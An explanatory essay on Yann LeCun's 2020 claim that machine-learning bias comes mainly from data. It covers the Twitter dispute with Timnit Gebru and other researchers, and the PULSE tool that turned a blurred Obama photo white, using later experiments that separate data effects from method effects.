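# Yann LeCun's 2020 claim that AI bias comes mainly from data, and the dispute over it

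## What LeCun claimed and how the dispute unfolded

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Deep learning, the branch behind nearly all current AI, uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. The computer changes these numbers little by little until the outputs are right. Many such systems work less well for some groups of people than for others, and researchers disagree about why.

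In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper named after a British student protest slogan, Catherine Stinson (2022) identifies a Twitter dispute in June 2020 as the point when the opposing positions became clear. The dispute was between Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had founded Black in AI. Many other researchers also thought LeCun was wrong, though they did not always agree on why.

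### Two meanings of "bias"

An office might use face recognition to let staff in. A camera at the door takes a picture, and a neural network decides whether it shows the same person as a photograph on file. The network's *training data* are pairs of photographs, each pair labeled "same" or "different". Its *architecture* is the layout of its computations, which engineers fix before training. Its *loss function* gives each answer a number that measures its error, large for a confident mistake and small for a hesitant one. Training repeatedly goes through the pairs and adjusts the network to lower the average of those numbers.

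Suppose 95 percent of the people in the photographs have lighter skin and 5 percent have darker skin, and the finished system gets 1 pair in 100 wrong for the lighter group and 20 in 100 wrong for the darker group. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, a little under 2 percent. A manager who looks only at that figure will think the door works, even though it fails one time in five for staff with darker skin. This is an example of *demographic bias*, which means that a system works worse for some groups of people or, if it draws faces, represents those groups less faithfully.

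*Inductive bias* is a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others, whatever the data. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) give the example of fitting a straight line, y = Ax + B, to some measurements. Two points are enough if the true relation is a straight line, but if it is y = x², the fitted line stays wrong however many points anyone collects. Every learning method needs some preference of this sort, because examples alone never determine what to expect in a new case. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, a review of the many uses of "bias", Waters and Honenberger (2025) therefore distinguish inductive bias from "racial bias" and "gender bias", which almost always mean that a system treats people of different groups differently.

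An inductive bias is not in itself a bias against anyone, but it can become one. Suppose the designers of the office door build a network that relies on sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and the camera in a dim lobby captures fewer of those contrasts on dark skin. That design choice then puts people with dark skin at a disadvantage. The participants in the 2020 dispute switched between the two meanings of "bias" more than once, which was partly why the dispute became heated.

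### From the demo to the farewell, 19 to 28 June 2020

LeCun had expressed this view before, in a tweet that Stinson cites. In December 2019, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in *The New York Times* that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, and LeCun shared the article with the comment "Bias in data can be fixed". Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) counted LeCun and Mullainathan among the "bias-fixers" and contrasted them with opponents such as Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin, who wanted developers to ask first whether a tool was necessary at all.

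Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, collected tweets from the June 2020 dispute in an essay for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. On 19 June a user called Bomze posted a demo that let anyone try PULSE, a research tool from Duke University that generates a sharp face to match a pixelated one. The next day another user, Chicken3gg, posted the result for a pixelated but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama. PULSE had generated a white man's face. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, commented that the image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI".

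LeCun replied to Wyble on 21 June, tweeting that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from FlickFaceHQ (properly Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits from a photo-sharing site), which "mainly contains white people pics". If the same system were trained on "a dataset from Senegal", he wrote, everyone would look African.

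Gebru answered the same day. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* quotes her opening words, "I'm sick of this framing. Tired of it", and her objection, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She referred LeCun to a tutorial she and a colleague had given that year at CVPR, one of the largest computer vision conferences, and to the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who had recently spoken at ICLR, a conference of which LeCun was president. Protests over racial injustice were under way around the world, and Gebru wrote that even then people in the field would not listen to those it marginalised.

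On Monday 22 June LeCun followed up with a thread of 17 tweets. He wrote that if he had wanted to blame data alone, he would have said that "ML systems are biased *only* when data is biased", and that he was "absolutely *not* making that reduction". The thread named several other causes of bias, but he maintained that in the case of PULSE "the bias clearly comes from the data". It ended with a request to discuss such questions "in a non-emotional and rational manner" and to avoid assuming bad intent. Gebru replied that she had better things to do. LeCun said he was sad that she would not discuss the substance.

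From then on, people commented on the tone of the exchange as much as its substance. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, objected that LeCun had answered an expert with a 17-tweet lecture without asking a question, and had ended by telling a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. Devin Guillory, a doctoral student at Berkeley, accused him of "gaslighting Black women and dismissing tons of scholarly work". VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the accusation in a column that sided with Gebru. Nicolas Le Roux of Google described LeCun's plea for calm as tone policing, which means attacking how a person speaks while ignoring what they say.

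Some people defended LeCun and praised his patience. One wrote that people were mischaracterising him and that "it's clear you are engaging in good faith". An anonymous account worried that the habits of the social justice movement were weakening people's ability to debate ideas at all, and LeCun endorsed the post. He also said that the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but for readers who knew less than she did. Ana Marasović, another researcher, thought this was far from obvious, since the thread was a reply to a tweet that had asked him to listen.

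Kurenkov's reading in The Gradient explains much of the dispute. LeCun's first tweet could mean that only data matter, or that data were the main problem in this one case. Gebru answered the first meaning, which she and her colleagues had been contesting for years, and LeCun protested that he had obviously meant the second. Kurenkov thought LeCun's reply was defensive and the misreading reasonable. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), an academic article from the following month, adds that similar arguments had taken place many times before, which sharpened the criticism.

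On Thursday 25 June LeCun wrote to Gebru that he admired her work and added, "I'm sorry that the way I communicated here became the story." She answered that it had become the story because it fitted a pattern of marginalisation. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, apologised the same day for how the conversation had escalated. On Sunday 28 June LeCun announced he was leaving Twitter, and asked everyone to stop attacking one another and to stop attacking Gebru in particular.

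### Three claims of different reach

LeCun's tweets of that week contain three claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

The *narrow claim* is that PULSE produced white faces because its generator had learned mostly from white faces. LeCun's argument for it is the Senegal case, in which the same system, trained on different photographs, would produce different faces. If that prediction is right, changing the data is enough to reverse the direction of the bias. Other factors could still matter, since changing the system while keeping the same photographs might also change the faces. LeCun also wrote that the dataset was "mainly" white but that "everyone" came out white. He may have been using "everyone" loosely, but if the method does turn a majority into the whole population, a count of the photographs does not explain that step.

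LeCun made the *general claim* on 22 June, in answer to critics. He wrote that engineers now feed raw inputs to generic deep learning architectures and concluded, "This leaves us with data as the primary source of bias." The claim covers modern deep learning as a whole, but it is weaker than the slogan of his first tweet because it allows for other sources of bias.

LeCun's *remedy claim* is that the most efficient fix is to "equalize the frequencies of categories of samples during training", which forces the network to use the features that matter for every category. The office door example shows why this might work. When 95 percent of the faces in the data are lighter, halving the errors on darker faces lowers the overall error rate by half a percentage point. Halving the already rare errors on lighter faces lowers it by almost as much, so training only slightly favors the first improvement.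 With equal numbers of lighter and darker faces, the first improvement lowers the overall rate by 5 points and the second by a quarter of a point.

Equalising is also different from making the data match the population. In *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), the news site The Verge pointed out that a dataset representative of the UK population would be mostly white, and that a system trained on it would do better on white faces. This is a good objection to representative data, but it doesn't apply to LeCun's remedy of equalising. Bridewell and colleagues raise a problem that does. Suppose a dataset has too few low-income households, and someone evens up the numbers with a convenient sample from one region. The categories are now balanced, but the model has learned what low income looks like in that region and will make mistakes elsewhere.

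### The argument for the general claim

LeCun never set the argument out in one place. Assembled from the tweets of 22 June, it runs:

1. Features designed by hand used to be a primary cause of bias.
2. Deep networks learn their own features from raw inputs.
3. Generic architectures do not favour any group of people.
4. Therefore data remain as the primary source of bias.

A feature is a property of the input on which a system bases its decision, such as the distance between the eyes or the darkness of a patch of skin. LeCun dated the era of hand-made features to only seven years earlier. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a survey of deep learning for *Nature*, write that for decades, building a pattern-recognition system took careful engineering and a lot of expertise to design the component that turned raw pixels into something a learning method could use. An engineer who chooses features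 that distinguish the faces she knows may well choose ones that distinguish other faces badly. With deep learning, she no longer makes that choice, and the argument is hard to dispute up to this point.

LeCun himself added the qualification that developers often build their systems on features from a network somebody else trained, and that those features carry over that network's biases. A defender of the general claim can reply that the bias still came from data, namely the data used to train the earlier network. But the developer who inherits the bias may not have access to that data, and balancing her own data will not necessarily remove it.

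LeCun's argument depends almost entirely on the idea that generic architectures favour nobody. He put this most clearly when he compared three designs that take raw pixels: logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs; a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer; and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. He wrote that choosing among them will not make a system "intrinsically biased towards people of certain types". This is sensible, because nothing in the definition of a convolution refers to skin, sex or age. Pedro Domingos, another well-known machine-learning researcher, went further in a 2020 article that Bridewell and colleagues quote, writing that learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula for a straight line can.

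But a rule that mentions no group can still sort people by group. Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. In United States census data, 6.8 percent of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of those who identify as white. Correcting the data would not have helped, because the surnames were accurate. The example involves no neural network, so it cannot refute a claim about deep learning. It does show that the absence of any reference to race in a procedure is weak evidence that the procedure treats races alike, as LeCun's remark about architectures requires.

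The inference also overlooks two causes of bias that LeCun himself listed in his thread. He attributed what he called societal bias to five causes: the data and how people collect and format them, the design of the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function (another name for the loss function), and how people deploy the system. The argument for the general claim rules out features and architecture but does not address the objective or deployment, so data is one of three remaining candidates. A defender could reply that deployment lies outside the system proper and that the usual loss functions are as generic as the usual architectures. The case for the general claim would then depend on whether a standard loss function treats groups alike, and the office door example, with its average of just under 2 percent, gives some reason to doubt that it does.

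### What the critics objected to

Gebru's objection was about harms, whereas all five items on LeCun's list are causes of bias. A system that makes equally few mistakes on everyone can still do damage through what people use it for, and listing more technical causes of bias does not address that damage. When LeCun insisted that he had never said "only", he therefore responded to the charge that he had blamed data alone, but not to her point about harms.

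Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech wrote that surely everyone in the discussion knew that learning algorithms have inductive biases that go beyond anything in the data. LeCun answered that he had meant bias in the everyday sense, not "ML theory-style inductive bias". Isbell made a stronger argument on 24 June. If networks learn their own features, he wrote, the designer's prejudices may shrink, but finding perfect data then becomes the only way to give the system any knowledge of its subject. He questioned whether that was a good design choice. In his view, blaming the data excuses designers from examining the assumptions in their designs. He took algorithmic bias to a wider audience that December in an invited talk at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2020) describes the talk as a version of *A Christmas Carol* with a blinkered theorist as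 Scrooge.

Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, agreed with the first tweet but thought it left out three points: some systems are biased regardless of the data, a perfectly unbiased dataset is practically impossible to make, and researchers had shown many times that a system trained on slightly biased data can become more biased than the data. The last effect is called *bias amplification*. If 70 percent of the cooks in a set of training photographs are women and the trained system labels 85 percent of cooks as women, the data explain the 70 percent, but something in the learning must explain the increase. This is Goldberg's strongest objection to the general claim, because part of the bias remains unexplained even if the data are skewed.

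El Mahdi El Mhamdi answered the Senegal example with a thought experiment. If the system were trained on the whole American population with a loss that squares each error, he wrote, almost everyone would look white, but if the loss used the absolute size of the error, more people might look Black. The choice of loss can change the output, since squared error is smallest at the average of the possible answers and absolute error at their median, but the direction he predicted is doubtful. Suppose ten faces fit a blurred picture equally well, seven of them light (scored 1) and three dark (scored 0). The average is 0.7, a somewhat darkened light face, while the median is 1, a fully light one. In this simple case, changing the loss alters the output while the data stay fixed, which supports El Mhamdi's broader point, but switching to absolute error makes the face lighter.

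David Ha, a research scientist at Google, argued that architectures are not neutral because of how they have been selected. Researchers keep the designs that score well on shared test sets. If those test sets contain mostly white faces, researchers will, over the years, keep the designs that suit white faces, and the skew in the data will become part of the method's inductive biases. Retraining such a network on balanced photographs would leave its design unchanged. Ha concluded that telling engineers to retrain with unbiased data was "not helpful". Of all the replies, this one connects the two meanings of bias most closely, and it could be tested by comparing architectures on the same balanced data to see whether the gap between groups changes.

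Alex Rubinsteyn responded to LeCun's claim about the remedy, writing "But that's also an algorithmic choice" and doubting that anyone can easily separate data from algorithm. His point is a strong one against equalising frequencies. An engineer can do this by collecting more photographs of the smaller group, by showing the network the existing photographs of that group more often, or by giving each of them more weight in the loss. The last two methods add no new faces to the collection, and whether they count as fixing the data or changing the training is close to a matter of taste.

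Maxim Raginsky, who works on learning theory, called LeCun's position "a bold assertion that needs proof". He wrote that researchers increasingly explain deep learning's successes by the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function, but drop that explanation when discussing bias. "You can't have it both ways," he wrote. The complaint is fair, although it shifts the burden of proof without showing that data are not the largest single factor. Neither side offered much proof that week, since LeCun's Senegal case and El Mhamdi's two loss functions were both predictions and neither man posted a result.

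## How PULSE turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white face

PULSE does *upsampling*, also called super-resolution. It produces a large, sharp picture from a small, coarse one. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) describe a version for faces that turns a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each input pixel becomes a square of 4,096 pixels. The input fixes little more than the average colour of each square, so the program has to make up everything finer, such as eyelashes, wrinkles and the edge of the lips.

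Many different faces, including faces of different skin colours, therefore shrink to the same coarse picture. A pixel records how much light reached the camera, so a pale face in dim light and a darker face in bright light can give nearly the same 256 values. People who saw the blurred photo recognised Obama and could fill in the missing detail, but PULSE had no information about who he was. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the face it returned as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair.

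Earlier upsampling programs mostly learned from pairs of coarse and sharp pictures, by minimizing the squared difference between their guess and the true sharp picture. When many faces fit the input, the guess with the smallest expected error is their average, which looks smeared. PULSE looks for one realistic face that matches the input when shrunk, and does not try to recover the original. It can produce a different face each time. Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) advertised this as a feature, promising "any number of uncannily lifelike possibilities" from one blurred image.

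### The generator and the search

PULSE has two parts, and only one of them, StyleGAN, learned from data. StyleGAN is a face generator that researchers at the chip company Nvidia built in 2018. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The real photographs were the 70,000 portraits in Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the collection LeCun blamed. After training, the generator can turn a list of 512 random numbers, called a *latent vector*, into a portrait of a person who does not exist. A small change to the numbers alters the face only slightly.

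The second part is a search through these latent vectors:

1. Pick a latent vector z at random and generate its face, G(z).
2. Shrink that face to 16 by 16 pixels, which gives DS(G(z)).
3. Compare it with the blurred input, I, by computing the *downscaling loss*, ‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ᵖ, a total of the pixel-by-pixel differences.
4. Calculate which small change to z would lower the loss fastest, and make that change.

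PULSE goes through steps 2 to 4 a total of 100 times, generating a new face each time, which takes about five seconds on one graphics processor. Menon and colleagues count the search as a success if the loss ends at 0.001 or less. The loss does not depend on who was in the original photograph, so a white face that shrinks to the right 256 pixels scores as well as a Black face that does.

The search also needs a rule to keep it among realistic faces, because some lists of 512 numbers produce distorted ones. Each number in a random latent vector comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of the 512 numbers therefore average about 1 and add up to about 512, so the vector's length is about √512, or 22.6. Nearly all random vectors lie near the surface of a sphere with that radius. PULSE keeps the search on this surface, whereas earlier methods added a penalty that pulled it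 toward the centre of the sphere, where random vectors almost never fall.

In practice, a single vector gave the search too little freedom to match its inputs. StyleGAN builds a face in 18 layers and normally feeds the same vector, after some processing, to all of them. PULSE lets the 18 copies differ but adds a penalty that grows with the angles between them. It can therefore produce a somewhat wider range of faces than StyleGAN does by itself.

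Forty people rated upsampled faces from 1 to 5 and gave PULSE an average of 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs and above the 2.92 for the best competing method. But the test faces came from CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that is almost 90 percent white. PULSE found a match for every one of them, so these tests showed no sign of a problem with race.

### Four explanations from the authors

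After the Obama picture spread, people tried PULSE on other faces. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning engineer, tested it on Kamala Harris, Lucy Liu and others. PULSE whitened them too, and turned some of the women into men. Menon and colleagues then revised their paper, adding a model card (a short statement of a system's uses and limits) and a section on four possible sources of the bias.

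The team first considered whether confining the search to a sphere was the cause. If StyleGAN had placed people of colour in thinly populated regions of the latent space, the search might never reach them. They ran PULSE on spheres of different radii, but this "did not seem to have an effect".

The next possibility was that the search failed more often for some groups. The first public version of the code returned a face even when it had found no match, so some of the white faces could have come from failed searches. To check, the team took 100 pictures per group from FairFace, a photo collection with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups, and ran PULSE five times on each. It found a match in 79.2 percent of runs for Black faces, 83.4 percent for white faces, 87.0 percent for East Asian and Middle Eastern faces, 87.4 percent for Indian and Southeast Asian faces, and 90.2 percent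 for Latino faces.

These rates do not explain the whitening. White faces had the second-lowest rate, and the gap between Black and white faces is 21 runs out of 500, with only 100 pictures in each group. The rates also don't measure the bias people had complained about, because a white face that matches a Black person's blurred photo counts as a success. *Image Resolution in Black and White* misreads the rates, reporting that the team had trained the system on a more diverse dataset and reached an "accuracy with respect to race" of 79 to 90 percent. The team used FairFace only for evaluation and did not retrain the generator, and the search involves no training.

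The third possibility was that the sphere contained plenty of faces of people of colour but the 100-step search kept missing them. If so, restarting from enough random points should find them. The team tried this and again saw no effect.

That left the generator, StyleGAN. Menon and colleagues observed that it produces white faces much more often than others. They cited a 2020 count by Joni Salminen and colleagues, who classified faces that StyleGAN had generated and found that 72.6 percent were white, 13.8 percent Asian, 10.1 percent Black and 3.4 percent Indian.

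This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on the tests that rule out the other three explanations. The paper gives no counts for the sphere and the restarts, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the team might have missed. In a note on the project's web page, which The Verge quoted, the team called the dataset the "likely" cause and acknowledged that there could be factors they did not know about.

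Later work supports their account of the generator. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues asked annotators to label 1,000 FFHQ portraits and found that 69 percent were white, 4 percent Black and 27 percent neither. They also trained a newer version of StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 faces, with 20, 50 and 80 percent Black faces and the rest white. Each time, the generated faces had the same racial mix as the training faces, within the margin of error. Salminen's figure of 10.1 percent Black faces in StyleGAN's output is higher than the 4 percent in FFHQ, but the two figures come from different labelling methods, so the difference does not show that the generator raised the share of Black faces.

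A generator that matched the racial mix of its training data would still produce a face that isn't white about three times in ten. Maluleke and colleagues found that *truncation* can reduce that share. Makers of demos often use this technique, which moves the latent vectors toward their average, because faces near the average look cleaner. With truncation at 0.5, where 1 means none, the share of Black faces from a generator trained on FFHQ fell from 4 percent to 0. Strong truncation made the output predominantly Black when the generator was trained on 80 percent Black faces, so truncation increases the share of whichever group is the majority.

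There is also some evidence that GANs learn biases their data do not contain. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that scores from the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, correlated strongly with a picture's colour and brightness. The paper concludes that the learned biases do not merely reflect the training data. But PULSE uses only the generator of an earlier StyleGAN model, so this finding is a reason to look for such effects in PULSE, not proof of them.

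### Klingemann's restarts

Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, blamed the search. On 21 June 2020 he posted several faces he had generated from the same pixelated picture of Obama, and more of them were non-white. He told The Verge that he had used "the same concept and the same StyleGAN model" with a different search, and wrote that just starting from different random points gave more variation.

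This may be compatible with the authors' finding that restarts made no difference, although the two results seem to conflict. Suppose each restart returned a random face from StyleGAN's usual mix, in which one face in ten is Black. Ten restarts would then include at least one Black face about 65 percent of the time, although on average nine faces in ten would not be Black. Klingemann could have picked out some variety while the authors saw the same overall tendency. He also warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples, which applies to his own pictures as much as to the one of Obama.

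How to interpret Klingemann's result also depends on where he searched. Menon and colleagues mention that more diverse faces seem to turn up when the 18 vectors can vary freely, but that a generator of human faces can then produce even pictures of cats. If Klingemann's search had more freedom than PULSE's, it may have reached faces that PULSE rules out. If it had the same freedom, his result counts against Menon and colleagues' dismissal of the third explanation. A few pictures on Twitter cannot settle this. A better test would run two search methods on the same generator and count the results.

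### Why the likeliest answer is always the majority

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran such a test, and they also explained mathematically why the search method should matter. Suppose 80 percent of animals are dogs and 20 percent are cats, and a program receives a picture so blurred that it is never more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Take the most catlike picture possible. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it shows a dog is

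0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 2/3.

Even then, "dog" is the better guess. A program that always gives the most likely answer will return a dog for every picture, so the output will contain no cats, although they make up a fifth of the animals. Because dogs outnumber cats 4 to 1, "cat" would be the better guess only if a cat were more than four times as likely as a dog to produce the picture.

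Jalal and colleagues propose *posterior sampling*, which draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability given the blurred picture. Of 900 pictures with this two-thirds probability of showing a dog, 600 would show dogs and 300 would show cats. The program that gives the most likely answer returns a dog every time, so it gets all 300 cats wrong. Posterior sampling returns a dog two times in three. On average, it turns 200 of the 300 cats into dogs and 200 of the 600 dogs into cats, so the output still has 600 dogs and 300 cats.

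This has two drawbacks. Posterior sampling makes 400 mistakes, while the other program makes 300. And although it makes the same number of mistakes on cats as on dogs, its error rate is 67 percent for cats and 33 percent for dogs.

Jalal and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. In their terms, a program achieves *proportional representation* when its output has the same mix of groups as the input, and *representation demographic parity* when every group has the same error rate. If one group is a majority and the blur sometimes hides who belongs to it, no program can achieve both. With the 900 pictures, an error rate of 10 percent for both animals would turn 60 dogs into cats but only 30 cats into dogs, so the output would have too few dogs.

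Equal error rates also depend on how someone draws the groups. A program that sometimes confuses South Asian and East Asian faces cannot have equal rates both for white and Asian people and for white, South Asian and East Asian people, because the confusion counts as a mistake only under the second grouping. Posterior sampling keeps the proportions right for every possible grouping without the programmer having to name any groups. Jalal and colleagues prove that it is the only method that can do this for every blurred input.

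PULSE starts at a random point and stops at some face that matches the blurred photo. It never computes which face is most likely, so the Bayes example does not describe it exactly. Whether this search favours the majority has to be tested by experiment.

### The cats-and-dogs test

Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, on photographs of cats and dogs in different proportions. They shrank test photographs to 8 by 8 pixels, restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, and used a classifier to count how many came back as the wrong animal. When the training data were unbalanced, the test photographs had the same mix of cats and dogs. Like PULSE, their posterior sampling moves through the latent space step by step, but it adds random noise at each step so that it produces each face about as often as that face's probability warrants.

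| Cats in training | Method | Cats that became dogs | Dogs that became cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 20% | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 50% | PULSE | 160 of 500 (32%) | 179 of 500 (36%) |
| 50% | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 (24%) | 146 of 500 (29%) |
| 80% | PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) |
| 80% | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |

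The results with cats and dogs support LeCun's Senegal prediction. When cats went from a fifth of the training photographs to four fifths, the bias reversed, and PULSE turned nearly every dog into a cat. Balancing the data cut the gap between the two animals from 79 percentage points to 4. This also supports his claim about the remedy, at least for two groups and a generator that someone can retrain.

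The critics can point to the first two rows, which use the same training data but different methods. Cats made up 20 percent of the test photographs, 5 percent of PULSE's output and 18 percent of the output from posterior sampling. PULSE therefore amplified the imbalance in its data, the effect Yoav Goldberg had raised in his reply to LeCun. Switching to posterior sampling cut the gap in error rates from 79 points to 44. Balancing the data reduced the gap more, but switching methods required no new photographs.

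PULSE also made fewer mistakes overall than posterior sampling on the 20 percent data, 111 against 129, so a developer who looked only at total accuracy would have chosen the more biased method. On balanced data PULSE made more mistakes, 339 against 265. A program that always returned the most likely animal would do at least as well as posterior sampling, apart from chance. PULSE's bias toward the majority is therefore similar to the Bayes example but not identical to it.

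Jalal and colleagues also tried PULSE and posterior sampling on the photo of Obama and on faces from FFHQ, and posterior sampling preserved the original features better. But it used a different kind of generator from PULSE, so the improvement may not come from the search method alone. When they counted results on faces, they grouped people by age and by whether they wore glasses, not by race.

### Whether a different loss would have helped

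El Mhamdi had blamed the loss function, predicting that more people might look Black with absolute error (L1) than with squared error (L2). But when most of the faces that fit a picture are light, absolute error makes the result lighter than squared error does.

Suppose that a pixel on the cheek has a brightness of 0.8 in 70 percent of the faces that fit a blurred picture, and 0.3 in the other 30 percent. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. For a guess g between the two values, the expected absolute error is 0.7 × (0.8 − g) + 0.3 × (g − 0.3), or 0.47 − 0.4g. This falls as g rises, so the guess with the smallest expected absolute error is the median, 0.8, and the darker faces have no effect on it.

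The prediction would be right if most of the faces that fit the picture were dark. With the percentages swapped, the mean is 0.45 and the median 0.3, so absolute error makes the pixel darker than squared error does. In general, absolute error gives a value typical of the majority, while squared error gives the average of all the faces.

Neither version of the argument describes PULSE, because both concern programs that learn by comparing their guess with the true sharp face, as the older upsampling methods did. StyleGAN learned by competing with a discriminator, and PULSE's search compares only the shrunken face with the blurred input. A perfect match gives zero loss whether or not the differences are squared, so the same faces qualify under either loss. The choice of loss could still affect which of those faces the search reaches first, but the argument about means and medians gives no way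 to predict which. The cats and dogs are better evidence that algorithmic choices can create bias than his example is.

### Retraining PULSE on balanced faces

The most direct way to test LeCun's narrow claim, that the generator's training photographs were to blame, is to retrain the generator. FFHQ has no race labels, so Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, used FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photographs. They also selected about 20,000 of these to make UnfairFace, which is more than 80 percent white, like common collections of celebrity faces. They trained PULSE and four other methods on each set. Then they shrank 1,400 test faces, 200 from each of seven racial groups, to 16 by 16 pixels and used a classifier to check whether each restored face matched the original's group.

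| Method | Wrong race, mostly white training | Wrong race, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |

PULSE improved by only 6 points, while DDRM, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise, nearly halved its errors. Posterior sampling did about equally well with either dataset. Anyone who had studied only one of the last two methods would have concluded either that bias comes mostly from data (DDRM) or that the racial mix of the data hardly matters (posterior sampling).

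The two pSp rows are relevant to LeCun's claim about the remedy. pSp uses a second network to convert the blurred picture directly into a latent vector, without a search. The fair version samples the racial groups more evenly during training and adds loss terms that reward keeping the right race. With the mostly white photographs, these changes reduced errors from 56 to 46 percent. Using the balanced photographs without these changes reduced errors to 37 percent, so the changes to training achieved about half as much as the balanced dataset. But the balanced dataset was also more than four times as large, so some of its advantage may come from size.

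In a second experiment, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged all the test faces of each racial group and shrank the averages to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves almost no information about race. They restored each of these seven blurs 100 times. A fair method should return all seven groups about equally often. After training on the mostly white photographs, the three methods that can produce different faces from the same blur returned mostly white faces, about 97 percent for PULSE, 94 percent for DDRM and 71 percent for posterior sampling. These shares follow from the paper's figures for how far white faces exceeded an equal share of one seventh.

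After training on balanced photographs, PULSE returned no white faces. Almost all its faces were Southeast Asian or Latino, and one of those two groups accounted for about 63 percent. The other two methods produced nearly equal shares of each group, except that Black faces remained rare. Balancing the data therefore replaced PULSE's bias toward white faces with a bias toward other groups, which the racial mix of the photographs does not explain.

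The narrow claim correctly explains why the faces were white, since every experiment that changed the training mix changed which group PULSE favoured. But it does not fully explain why nearly everyone became white. A dataset that is about 70 or 80 percent white does not force a method to return white faces 97 percent of the time, and the search contributed a good part of that result. LeCun's statement that in this case "the bias clearly comes from the data" is therefore too strong, and so is Klingemann's view that the search is to blame rather than the data.

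This may not fully apply to the original tool, because Laszkiewicz and colleagues retrained a newer StyleGAN on smaller pictures. Their race classifier is also right only about 71 percent of the time on FairFace, although they kept only test photographs that it had classified correctly. The better-behaved method, posterior sampling, tended to produce blurry pictures, which is a practical drawback because sharpness is the main reason to use an upsampling tool.

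### Later tools for reconstructing and editing faces

*Gone With the Bits* (2025) reports racial bias in neural compression of face images at low data rates. Such compression resembles upsampling because a network has to rebuild a face from very little stored information.

PULSE's search worsened the imbalance in its built-in model of faces, StyleGAN, but not every program amplifies bias in this way. *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction* (2026) examined programs that estimate the shape of a head from a photograph by adjusting a built-in statistical model of faces. The built-in models fit older people worse and smoothed away the fine shapes of their faces. In one model, the correlation between a man's age and the error on his cheeks was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The reconstruction programs passed this bias on to their results but did not seem to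 make it worse.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested models that edit photographs according to written instructions. Most of them made most kinds of edit about equally well for both genders and all skin tones, but they also made changes nobody had asked for, and these differed between groups. On one set of celebrity photographs, every model showed significant gender bias in the unrequested changes, and on a second set the tests found significant gender or skin-tone bias. All the models showed age bias, usually altering older faces more. The study checked that its measure of facial similarity was not causing the differences, and traced them to the editing models. It did not retrain those models on other photographs, so it cannot separate the effect of their data from that of their design.

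## How the make-up of training data affects each group

To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. The data should matter in such a test, because most training procedures only lower the average loss and contain no instruction about demographic groups. Each group counts toward that average in proportion to its share of the examples, so an engineer who changes the shares changes which network scores best, even if she keeps the same architecture and loss function. This is the best argument for LeCun's claim that data are the primary source of bias.

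Write w₁ and w₂ for the shares of two groups, and L₁(θ) and L₂(θ) for the average loss on each group when the network's adjustable numbers have the values θ. Training then minimises

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ)

The office door's overall error rate was a sum of this kind, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The weights matter only when no single setting of θ suits both groups. The compromise then ends up closer to the setting that suits the larger group.

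### A model with one adjustable number

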